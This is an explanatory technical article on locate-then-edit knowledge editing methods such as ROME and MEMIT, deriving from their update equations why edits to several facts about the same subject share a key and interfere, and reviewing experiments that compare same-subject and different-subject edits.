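# Why edits to several facts about one subject interfere in language models

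## How facts are edited into a model's weights

Knowledge editing changes chosen facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Retraining a large model every time a company replaces its chief executive or a player changes teams would cost far too much. Locate-then-edit methods, one family of editors, pick a few layers of the network and rewrite their weights with a closed-form formula. These methods do well on scattered facts. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used their editor MEMIT to write 10,000 facts at once into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of those facts.

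Editing several facts about one person is harder. Suppose someone edits a model to give a basketball player called James a new team, and the model then names that team. After a second edit changes James's citizenship, the model gives the new citizenship but may no longer name the new team. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, found that later edits disturb earlier ones in this way when the subject is the same. If the second edit had been about Messi, the model would probably still name James's new team.

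### Where the edit goes

Editing methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (James, plays for, Lakers). The subject and relation form a prompt, "James plays for the", which the model should complete with the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector called the hidden state for each one. In each block of the network, attention updates that vector with information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) updates each token's vector separately. The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix widens the hidden state, usually fourfold (from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL). The second, here called $W$, brings the result back to the original width, and the block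 adds this output to the hidden state.

Locate-then-edit methods of this kind change only $W$. They rest on an idea from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each hidden unit of the MLP as a memory cell: the unit responds to some pattern in the text and contributes a vector that favours the tokens likely to follow. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a coarser view for their editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They call the whole vector entering $W$ the key, $k$, and the whole vector leaving it the value, $v$. The matrix stores an association if $Wk = v$, and one matrix can hold a great many such pairs approximately. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

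The choice of the subject's last token came from an experiment. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts for 1,000 facts that it completed correctly and added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the network's internal states one at a time. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token over runs of ten layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

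Sometimes a model relies more on an earlier token of the subject than on the last one. To locate "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, GPT-2 XL relies on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". Still, editing works much better at the subject's last token than at the end of the question. On a set of edited questions in *Everything is Editable* (2024), moving the edit to the question's last token cut ROME's accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%.

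### Computing the key and the value

To get the key, ROME runs text ending in the subject through the model and reads off the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token. This vector shifts with whatever stands before the subject, so ROME averages it over short random prefixes, 50 of them in the original description:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is the $j$-th prefix, and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector at the last token of the text in brackets. The formula does not include the relation.

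The value takes more work, because the unedited model does not yet produce it. ROME treats it as an unknown vector $z$, substitutes $z$ for the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent while all the weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

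The first term pushes the model to continue the prompt $p$ ("James plays for the") with the new object $o^*$. $P_z$ stands for the model's predictions with $z$ in place and $P$ for its original ones. The second term measures how much $z$ changes the predictions on a prompt $p'$ of the form "James is a". It partly protects the model's other knowledge about James, but only through that one prompt.

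MEMIT computes keys in the same way but spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a change to the hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model output the new fact. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current and target states, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer because editing one layer changes the inputs to later ones.

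In both methods, the relation affects the edit only through the value. James's team and his citizenship therefore yield two different values, and the editor computes each separately.

### The two update rules

ROME looks for the new matrix $\hat W$ that sends the new key exactly to the new value and otherwise disturbs the outputs for existing keys as little as possible. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

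The residual $v - Wk$ is the difference between the wanted output and the present one. $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from ordinary text. It is called the covariance matrix, though strictly it is an uncentred second moment because the mean is not subtracted. Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $\hat W k = v$, so the edited matrix produces exactly the wanted output for $k$. The edit also moves the outputs for other keys along the same residual, by an amount that depends on their overlap with $k$.

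MEMIT handles many facts at once. It stacks their keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$:

$$\hat W = W + (V - WK)\,K^\top\left(\lambda C + KK^\top\right)^{-1}$$

This $\hat W$ minimises the sum of two squared errors: the change in outputs on ordinary keys, weighted by $\lambda$, and the difference between the edited keys' outputs and their new values. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) showed in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective. ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT balances storing it against preserving other outputs. The difference hardly matters for single edits to one layer. In GPT-J, both methods had a combined score of 92.34 out of 100.

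Both rules need $C$ because nobody has a list of the keys the model learned in pretraining. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ once from Wikipedia text, using 100,000 samples for GPT-J, and reused it for all edits. $C$ is large and $C^{-1}$ is small in directions where ordinary keys are large and frequent, so the update puts little weight on those directions.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly MEMIT protects old associations. In the derivation, $\lambda C$ stands in for the sum of $kk^\top$ over every old key, so $\lambda$ acts like the number of old keys. The MEMIT paper uses 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX. ROME has no such setting because any constant multiplying $C$ cancels out of the fraction in its update formula.

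When MEMIT makes a single edit to one layer, the output for the edited key moves a fraction $a/(1+a)$ of the way to its target, where $a = k^\top C^{-1}k/\lambda$. Averaged over the text that supplied $C$, $k^\top C^{-1}k$ equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. An average key would thus have $a \approx 1.1$, and its output would move just over halfway. Keys at the ends of names may well be less typical, which would move their outputs further, and the later layers make up some of the shortfall. Still, MEMIT does not guarantee that an edit fully reaches its target, even when no other edit competes with it.

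Meng and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on GPT-J and found, as expected, that higher values preserved more of the model's other behaviour but weakened the edits. The best combined score came near 10,000. The best setting differs from model to model. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, edited Llama-3 in batches of 1,024. Raising $\lambda$ from 50,000 to a million cut success on the edited prompts from 97.7% to 33.2%, while the share of neighbouring facts left intact rose from 73.2% to 87.6%. Lowering $\lambda$ does not always strengthen edits, since both figures were worse at 10,000 (93.5% and 53.0%) than at 50,000.

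### Why facts about one subject share a key

In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later words cannot affect its state at any layer. The model's internal vectors at "James" are therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "plays for" or "is a citizen of". This makes the key identical for both edits, which require one matrix to turn the same input into two different outputs. The same conflict arises between edits to Apple's chief executive and its headquarters, an example from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026).

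Published descriptions of the key can obscure this. *MuEdit* (2026) describes the key as encoding the subject and the relation together, and Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with the phrase "The president of USA is". The key for that phrase does encode the relation, because "The president of" comes before "USA".

Word order therefore matters, and Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured how much. They took 100 facts about one man, John Smith, and computed the average distance between the keys in a small Qwen2.5 model. With sentences like "John Smith's father is Bob" the distance was 0.0. With "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob" it rose to 10.5. Keys for different people lay about 26 apart under either wording, so putting the relation first opened up some 40% of the normal distance between strangers. (Taken literally, ROME's formula with random prefixes and a bare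 subject would give one key here as well. The distance of 10.5 belongs to keys read inside the full sentence.)

Earlier words can also spoil an edit to a single fact. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examines facts that broke the whole model when ROME edited them. For these facts, the key with a random prefix differs greatly from the key without one. A version of ROME that used only prefixed keys kept the model stable, but the edits failed on prompts without a prefix. When the prompt began with one of the random prefixes, every edit succeeded in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Such large differences between keys seem to be unusual. Liu and colleagues compared keys for the same fact asked as a statement, a question and an instruction, and found cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction.

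Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text. These models read in both directions, so a subject token can attend to a relation on its right. When they let subject tokens in one of the models, LLaDA-8B, attend only to the relation's words in the first layer, 84% of that layer's causal effect remained. The relation's wording thus enters the key from the start, so James's team and citizenship would no longer share a key. This suggests that one-way attention causes the identical keys, since these models also look facts up in their MLPs.

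### Batches, sequences and measures of success

Batch editing writes all the facts in one update. It computes every residual from the original weights, and a single matrix inverse balances the edits against each other. Sequential editing writes the facts one after another, so $W$ in the formula is the matrix produced by the previous edit. The standard rules leave $C$ unchanged, so the next edit gives no special protection to keys that were just edited. ROME can only edit sequentially, while MEMIT can do either or write a sequence of batches. Yoon and colleagues found that for 4,096 edits to Llama-3, four successive batches of 1,024 worked better overall than one large batch, although the large batch did less harm to neighbouring facts.

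The MEMIT paper excludes contradictory requests from a batch, meaning requests that share a subject and a relation but name different objects. Two facts with the same subject and different relations are still allowed. Such pairs are rare in CounterFact, the standard test set, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects, so an editing method can score very well on it even though the edited facts almost never share a key.

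Researchers usually report three measures:

- **Efficacy** is success on the prompt used for the edit. On CounterFact an edit counts as a success if the new object is more probable than the old one. On zsRE, a question-answering set, the new object must be the model's top answer, which is stricter.
- **Paraphrase** applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt.
- **Locality**, or specificity, is the share of other facts that survive. CounterFact checks subjects that shared the old object: after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the Louvre should still be there.

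Many papers combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down. An editor that barely changes the model therefore can't get a high combined score just by having high locality. After 10,000 edits with MEND, an older editor, GPT-J had a locality score of 83.0%, but its efficacy was 15.7%, barely above the untouched model's 15.2%.

These locality tests cover only other subjects, so the score does not change if an edit to James's team damages the model's unedited knowledge of his birthplace.

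### Three kinds of harm

An edit can go wrong in three ways, which experiments do not always distinguish. It can erase an earlier edit, as in the case of James's team, fail to take hold, or damage facts it was not meant to change, along with the model's wider abilities. The first can happen only when edits are made in sequence. Edits in a batch are made together, so a conflict between them over a shared key causes new edits to fail or come out weak.

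Edits can interfere with one another even when they concern different subjects. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to make up to 1,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence, never editing the same subject twice. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model's recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened and it slowly forgot earlier edits. Somewhere between the 100th and 1,000th edit, new edits began to fail, and the model abruptly forgot most of the old ones and could no longer do ordinary language tasks.

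*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traces the abrupt collapse largely to a fault in the original code. With a corrected version, GPT-J went through 5,000 sequential edits without collapsing. Slower damage is a more general problem. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL over a long run of edits, using the sum of its absolute entries or a similar norm. It grew by 317% under ROME and by 61% under MEMIT, and they link this growth to the loss of general abilities.

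A fair test of same-subject interference therefore needs a control group with the same number of edits to different subjects, because some loss would occur anyway. It also needs to check each edit twice, right after it is made and again at the end of the sequence. A final check alone cannot distinguish an edit that never worked from one that a later edit erased.

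## What the update equations predict for edits with a shared key

The update rules let us predict how much one edit should disturb another without running an experiment. This section derives those predictions from simplified rules that treat one layer as a plain matrix and take the keys and targets as given. The predictions cover only how far the matrix's output moves. Whether the model then answers correctly also depends on how the rest of the network processes that output.

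### How much of one edit reaches another key

For an edit with key $k_i$ and residual $r_i$, ROME adds this matrix to $W$:

$$\Delta W = \frac{r_i\,(C^{-1}k_i)^\top}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}$$

Multiplying by some other key $k_j$ gives the change in that key's output. Since $C$ is symmetric, $(C^{-1}k_i)^\top k_j$ is the single number $k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j$, and so

$$\Delta W\,k_j = p(k_i,k_j)\,r_i, \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}$$

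*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derived this number, the interference coefficient, to explain why long runs of edits fail. It is the share of edit $i$'s change that also reaches key $j$. If an edit pushes James's output towards "Lakers", the output for a key with a coefficient of 0.3 gets 30% of the same push, whatever that key represents.

The effects of later edits simply add up. ROME sends $k_j$ exactly to $v_j$, and after $n$ edits in sequence the output for that key is

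$$W_n k_j = v_j + \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} p(k_i,k_j)\,r_i$$

where each $r_i$ uses the matrix as it stood just before edit $i$. The first edit in a sequence collects interference from all the others, and the last collects none. For a fact that nobody edited, the sum runs over every edit.

MEMIT needs one more step because it writes only part of each residual. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after someone adds the product of a vector with itself. For a single edit, with $a = k_i^\top(\lambda C)^{-1}k_i$, the identity gives

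$$k_i^\top\left(\lambda C + k_ik_i^\top\right)^{-1} = \frac{k_i^\top(\lambda C)^{-1}}{1+a}$$

The output for $k_j$ therefore moves by $\frac{a}{1+a}\,p(k_i,k_j)\,r_i$. The factor $\frac{a}{1+a}$ is the share of the residual that MEMIT writes for the edited key. The factor $p(k_i,k_j)$ is the same coefficient as in ROME, because $\lambda$ cancels out of it. For a single edit, $\lambda$ controls the size of the change MEMIT writes for the edited key, but not the proportion of that change that also applies to another key.

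### The coefficient in whitened space

The coefficient looks simpler after a change of coordinates. Let $u = C^{-1/2}k$. This rescaling is called whitening: in the new space, keys from ordinary text vary equally in all directions, whereas in the original space a few directions dominate. The coefficient becomes

$$p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{u_i^\top u_j}{u_i^\top u_i} = \frac{\|u_j\|}{\|u_i\|}\cos\theta$$

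where $\theta$ is the angle between the two whitened keys. At a right angle the coefficient is zero and the edits leave each other alone. It is negative when the keys point away from each other, and it can exceed 1 if $u_j$ is much longer than $u_i$. It also depends on the order: the effect of edit $i$ on key $j$ can differ from the effect of edit $j$ on key $i$. Hu and colleagues read a value near 1 as a sign that two keys are similar, which is only safe if their whitened lengths are similar too.

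Whitening also determines the typical size of the coefficient for unrelated keys. If two keys come independently from the text that supplied $C$, their whitened inner product has a root mean square of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and their whitened squared lengths average $d$. Dividing the first by the second gives a typical coefficient of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In GPT-J, where each key has 16,384 entries, this is 1/128, or less than 1%.

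Such small effects still accumulate. If their signs vary at random, $n$ unrelated edits with residuals of similar size move a key's output by about $\sqrt{n/d}$ of one residual. In GPT-J, roughly 16,000 of them would move it as far as one edit to the same key. This probably underestimates interference in real models, where Hu and colleagues found that the distribution of coefficients has a sharp peak at zero but also a heavy tail of pairs with much larger values. They expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, which would happen if the edits moved the output in the same direction.

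### Why C cannot separate identical keys

For two facts about James, $k_i = k_j = k$. The numerator and denominator of the coefficient are then equal, so $p = 1$. This holds for every invertible $C$, whether it comes from Wikipedia, a better corpus, or is the identity matrix. Whitening by $C^{-1/2}$ can widen the angle between different keys, but it maps equal keys to equal vectors.

The result does not depend on the form of the update, because any change $\Delta W$ produces a single vector $\Delta W k$ for the shared key $k$. The part of that vector used to edit James's citizenship is therefore also present when someone asks about his team. Dong and colleagues call this problem key collision.

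When keys differ slightly, however, $C$ does affect how much an edit to one carries over to the other. In an invented example, the keys are $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (1, 0.1)$, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. The original keys are less than 6 degrees apart. Whitening multiplies the second entry by ten, which gives $u_1 = (1,0)$ and $u_2 = (1,1)$, now 45 degrees apart. The coefficients are $p(k_1,k_2) = 1$ and $p(k_2,k_1) = 0.5$, so an edit to the first key carries over to the second in full, while an edit to the second carries over to the first at half strength. Identical keys always have a coefficient of 1, but this example shows that different keys can have one too.

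The same stretching may have a drawback. Liu and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that it also magnifies the small differences between wordings of one fact.

Two subjects can also share a key. In GPT-J's first layer, Hu and colleagues found a coefficient of 1.00 between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there to one man's native language would change the other's as well. (MEMIT starts at layer 3 in GPT-J.)

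### A batch averages its targets

To illustrate the effect of a shared key, let $a = 9$, so that a lone edit moves the output 90% of the way to its target. This value is chosen for convenience. With MEMIT's usual $\lambda$ of 15,000, it corresponds to a key whose whitened squared length is about eight times the GPT-J average.

Now put $n$ edits with this key into one batch. Every column of $K$ is $k$, so $KK^\top = n\,kk^\top$, and the residuals enter the formula only through their sum. Sherman–Morrison gives

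$$\Delta W\,k = \frac{a}{1+na}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

MEMIT scales each residual by $9/19$ (47%) for two edits and by $9/91$ (10%) for ten. The output still moves $na/(1+na)$ of the way from its old position to the average of the targets, which is 95% for two edits and 99% for ten. This follows from ordinary least squares, because when one output has several targets, their mean gives the smallest total squared error.

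Retuning $\lambda$ does not help much, because the share $a/(1+na)$ stays below $1/n$ however large $a$ becomes. An average GPT-J key, with $a \approx 1.1$, would get a share of 34% in a batch of two and 9% in a batch of ten. A weak key and a strong one would therefore get about the same small share in a batch of ten.

The damage from averaging depends on the residuals. If all the edits want the same output, sharing a key helps, and two edits would reach 95% of the target change instead of the 90% that one reaches alone. If the residuals have equal lengths and are at right angles, two edits are each applied at 47% strength, and the final output misses each target by 71% of the original distance. With ten edits it misses by 95%, so by that measure each edit has achieved almost nothing. The model may still give the right answer at 47% strength, since the new object only needs to score higher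 than the alternatives.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, arrived at the same dilution separately. They write the change for edit $i$ as a mixture of all the residuals in the batch, $\Delta W k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij} r_j$, so that $\beta_{ii}$ is the weight on the edit's own residual. Let $G$ be the matrix that the rule inverts. Adding another key $k_j$ to the batch lowers the edit's own weight to

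$$\beta_{ii}^{\text{new}} = \beta_{ii} - \frac{(k_i^\top G^{-1}k_j)^2}{1 + k_j^\top G^{-1}k_j}$$

If the added key is identical and $\beta_{ii}$ starts at 0.9, the weight falls by $0.81/1.9$, from 0.90 to 0.47, as in the worked example.

Dai and colleagues also plotted these weights for two subjects in real edits. As they edited more facts about a subject together, each edit's own weight fell steadily and the weights on that subject's other residuals rose. Weights on other subjects stayed negligible. Each edit's own weight was still the largest. Identical keys would have made all the weights within a subject equal, so the keys in those batches must have differed somewhat, perhaps because the prompts had different words before the subject.

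The equations for nearly identical keys show how much a small difference is worth. Take two edits whose whitened keys have equal length and cosine $\rho$. In a batch, the weights on an edit's own residual (plus sign) and on the other edit's residual (minus sign) are

$$\frac12\left[\frac{a(1+\rho)}{1+a(1+\rho)} \pm \frac{a(1-\rho)}{1+a(1-\rho)}\right]$$

With $a = 9$, this gives the second and third columns below. The last column shows what would happen if MEMIT made the edits one after the other without protecting the first edit.

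| Whitened cosine | Batch: own residual | Batch: other edit's residual | Sequence: share of second residual reaching first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 6% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 24% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 51% | 43% | 89% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 90% |

Batch editing handles moderate overlap well because it solves for both edits together and can use the direction in which their keys differ. At a cosine of 0.5, only 6% of the other edit's residual leaks in, compared with 45% when the edits are made in sequence. Lowering $\lambda$ improves the separation for any cosine below 1, but it also causes larger changes to other knowledge. At a cosine of exactly 1, the term with $1-\rho$ vanishes, so lowering $\lambda$ can't separate the edits.

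*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) showed that MEMIT's rule becomes EMMET, a batch version of ROME, as the weight on the new edits grows without limit. EMMET requires every edit to be stored exactly, so two edits with the same key $k$ require both $\hat Wk = v_1$ and $\hat Wk = v_2$, which is impossible if the values differ. Computing the update also requires inverting $K^\top C^{-1}K$, the matrix of whitened inner products between the edited keys. Two identical keys give this matrix two identical rows, so it has no inverse.

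One vector can still hold several facts about James. The unedited model has only one vector at his name, and it can answer questions about his team, his citizenship and his birthplace. The edits interfere because the editor optimises each new value separately. It optimises the value for his team only to produce the right team, and the value for his citizenship only to produce the right country, so nothing directs the two optimisations towards a vector that would do both. Averaging the results need not produce such a vector either.

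### Sequential edits can overwrite or add

When edits are made one after another, the outcome depends on which version of the model the editor uses to compute the second target.

Let $y_0 = W_0k$ be the original output for James, and let $d_1 = v_1 - y_0$ be the change the first edit is meant to make. With $a = 9$, the output after that edit is $y_0 + 0.9\,d_1$. Assume for now that the rule has no term to protect earlier edits.

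In the first case, the editor computed the second target $v_2$ in advance on the original model. It now measures the gap between the present output and $v_2$ and closes 90% of it. Only a tenth of the first edit's contribution is left:

$$y_2 = y_0 + 0.09\,d_1 + 0.9\,d_2, \qquad d_2 = v_2 - y_0$$

The first edit has dropped from 90% to 9%, and a third edit of this kind would take it below 1%. ROME closes the whole gap each time, so it would leave nothing of the first edit. The second target contains no trace of the first edit, so the editor overwrites James's new team as it moves towards that target.

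In the second case, the editor computes the target on the model that already contains the first edit. Meng and colleagues define MEMIT's target as the present hidden state plus a change $\delta$, so running the whole procedure afresh for each request leads here. The second update adds 90% of its own change to what is already there:

$$y_2 = y_0 + 0.9\,d_1 + 0.9\,\delta_2$$

All of the first edit's contribution is still in the output. Whether the model still names the new team depends on whether that answer tolerates the addition of $\delta_2$. The optimisation that finds $\delta_2$ makes the model state the new citizenship and never checks the team, so it may land on a harmless direction or a destructive one. The update equations do not decide between them. (The changes also add up if the editor measures the second residual, $v_2 - y_0$, on the original weights and never measures it again.)

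The first edit is less likely to survive as more are added. If ten edits make changes of equal length at right angles to one another, the last nine combine into a disturbance three times the size of the first edit.

"Later edits overwrite earlier ones" can describe two different processes. The first edit's change may have nearly disappeared from the matrix, or it may still be there but be outweighed by other changes. A final check on James's team would show a failure in both cases. Telling them apart would require projecting the final output onto $d_1$ to see how much of the first change remains.

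### Protecting the first edit holds back the second

Many newer editors add a term that protects earlier edits. They store the key $k$ of each earlier edit and add $kk^\top$ to the matrix that the update rule inverts, which penalises changes to the outputs for those keys. This has little effect on a new edit when the old keys belong to other subjects. But if the new edit has the same key as an earlier one, the term penalises exactly the change required for the new edit.

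By the $t$-th edit to one key, the inverted matrix is $\lambda C + t\,kk^\top$. The update therefore writes the new residual at

$$\frac{a}{1+ta}$$

With $a = 9$, the first edit gets 90%, the second 47%, the third 32% and the tenth 10%. The $t$-th edit gets the same fraction as each edit in a batch of $t$, but what happens to the earlier edits again depends on the targets.

If the editor computes each change on the current model, the first edit's 90% stays in place, and each new edit enters at a lower strength than the one before. The latest edits would fail to take hold properly. The first fact is also at some risk, since 47% of the second change still applies to its key.

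If the targets are fixed vectors and the editor measures each residual on the current weights, the output for a shared key instead becomes a running average of the targets, which favours neither early nor late edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, treating editing as recursive least squares, a way to update a least-squares solution as each new data point arrives. The second edit moves James's output 47% of the way to its target and takes the first edit down from 90% to 47%. The final matrix is the same as if the editor had written everything in one batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves this equivalence for edits in general, as long as the keys and targets stay fixed.

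The table shows the results for two edits to one key. Percentages are relative to each edit's own change. The second edit's change is a different vector when the editor computes its target on the edited model rather than the original.

| How the editor writes the two facts | First change remaining | Second change written |
|---|---|---|
| One batch | 47% | 47% |
| Sequence, no protection, second target from original model | 9% | 90% |
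| Sequence, no protection, second target from edited model | 90% | 90% |
| Sequence with protection, second target from original model | 47% | 47% |
| Sequence with protection, second target from edited model | 90% | 47% |

Partial protection does not prevent the interference. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* includes a setting $\beta_1$ that runs from 0, for no protection, to 1, for the full term. At 0.5, the second edit in the example would get 62% of its residual. But the citizenship and team facts have the same key, so whatever share of the second residual reaches the citizenship fact also reaches the team fact. Strengthening the second edit therefore always increases the disturbance by the same amount. Wang and colleagues note that unlimited weight on past edits turns protection into a hard constraint. For a repeated key, that constraint would be $\Delta W k = 0$, so no second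 edit could change anything about James.

### What spreading the edit over layers leaves out of the example

The example treats a single layer, whereas MEMIT closes the gap in steps over layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Under the rough assumption that each layer's change reaches layer 8 unaltered and $a = 9$ in every layer, a lone edit would reach 98% of its target instead of 90%, because each layer closes part of the gap that earlier layers left. For an average key with $a \approx 1.1$, the figure would rise from 52% to 79%.

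Spreading the update across layers does not separate edits that share a key. MEMIT's change to layer 3 alters the vector at "James", but the vector is still the same for the team prompt and the citizenship prompt. The two edits therefore also share a key at layer 4 and at every later layer up to layer 8. The extra layers bring the output closer to the average of the targets. Under the same assumptions, a batch of two would end with each residual at just under 50%, and a batch of ten with each at 10%.

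The assumption that changes pass through unaltered is doubtful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* by inserting each layer's share of the change directly into that layer's output. In the first edited layer, the share raised the probability of the new object by less than 0.1 in all three models, while a change optimised for that layer alone raised it by close to 1. Some of this gap is expected because the share is only a fifth or a sixth of the full change. But the cosine similarity between the two outputs also fell with distance from the last edited layer, so a vector computed for layer 8 is not just a scaled version of what layer 3 needs. Real edits may therefore fall short of the figures above even without competing edits.

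Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error that this spreading causes in the weight update. They infer that the limit rises with the number of sequential edits because the matrix of past keys grows. However, the formula uses the inverse of that matrix, so for a repeated key the relevant factor shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+ta)$. The residuals could still grow enough to outweigh this, but the formula alone does not show that they do.

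Editing several layers also complicates history protection. An edit at layer 3 changes the keys at layers 4 to 8, so a key stored during James's first edit may no longer match his key at the second. In that case, the protecting term applies to the old key, so the second edit would meet less resistance than $a/(1+ta)$ implies and the first would have less protection. For the same reason, the proof that sequential and batch editing can give identical results covers only single layers, or several layers whose targets do not depend on one another.

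## Experiments comparing same-subject and different-subject edits

To test whether colliding edits make the model give wrong answers, experiments usually compare edits about one subject with the same number of edits spread across many subjects. They then count how many of the new facts the model gives.

### More facts per subject, fewer successful edits

Duan and colleagues began with a pilot on GPT-J, using MEMIT and facts from CounterFact. They kept the total number of edits fixed and varied the number per subject from one to three. As the number per subject rose, success on the edited prompts and on paraphrases dropped, whether the edits were made in sequence or in batches. The edits preserved neighbouring facts equally well in all three conditions, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. Because every run had the same number of edits, general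 damage to the model can't account for the drop.

At most 764 subjects in CounterFact have three or more facts, too few to study the question much further. Duan and colleagues built a new benchmark, S2RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing), from YAGO, a database that combines Wikipedia with other sources. S2RKE has 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects and covers 43 relations. Every subject has at least three facts, and the average is 4.9, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. (An appendix gives 3,704 subjects, but only 4,503 fits the average.) Subjects who are people have the most facts, 9.6 on average.

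One entry concerns *Double Xposure*, a 2012 film by Li Yu. The edits change its location from China to Głogów County, its date from 2012 to 1910, and its running time from 6,300 seconds to 7,200. All three edit prompts begin with the film's name, so ROME and MEMIT would compute the same key for all three.

The main experiment tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. Three of them, ROME, MEMIT and PMET, compute keys and values. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that also takes attention outputs into account when it optimises the value. Of the other three, FT is ordinary fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight may move, MEND trains small helper networks that turn a fine-tuning gradient into an edit, and KN selects individual neurons and changes their weights.

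Duan and colleagues compared edits that all concerned the same subject with edits that each concerned a different subject. They ran each test 30 times with different facts and combined the scores. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject, while the scores for FT, MEND and KN hardly changed.

### Changing only the name

Facts about one film may differ from facts about many separate subjects in other ways too. For example, the relations may be harder to edit, or the new objects less familiar to the model. Dong and colleagues removed these differences by taking 100 facts about people from Wikidata, each with a different relation, and making two copies of the list. Every fact in the first copy is about John Smith, while each fact in the second is about a different person. For example, the first copy includes "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama", and the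 second includes "Paul Morand's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama".

They then wrote each list into four models in a single batch of 100. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded.

| Model | MEMIT, John Smith | MEMIT, distinct | PMET, John Smith | PMET, distinct | Fine-tuning, John Smith | Fine-tuning, distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
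| GPT-J | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

MEMIT stored practically every fact when the facts were about 100 different people, but only about a third when the same facts were all about one man, John Smith. Even a third may be an overestimate. Five of the 24 scores are exactly 0.23 and none is lower, which suggests that a model can score about that much without learning anything from the edits. If so, MEMIT wrote very little about John Smith into GPT-J.

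This result fits the prediction that when $n$ edits in a batch share one key, each gets at most $1/n$ of its intended change. It is a weak test, though, because almost any strong interference would bring the score near the floor at $n = 100$. Smaller batches are more informative. MEMIT's success fell sharply with only two facts about John Smith in the batch, and it was below 50% with ten. With distinct subjects, success barely changed between one fact and 100. Under the equations, two edits that share a key each get a little under half of their intended change, and the drop at two facts suggests that half is often too little to make the model state the new fact.

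A weakness of the design is that all the same-subject results depend on one name, John Smith, which is very common and may have an unusual key. The 100 facts in his new biography also come from a number of real people, and facts that do not fit together might be harder to edit into a model. However, Duan and colleagues found the same loss on S2RKE, which covers thousands of subjects of six kinds, so the effect is not peculiar to this name.

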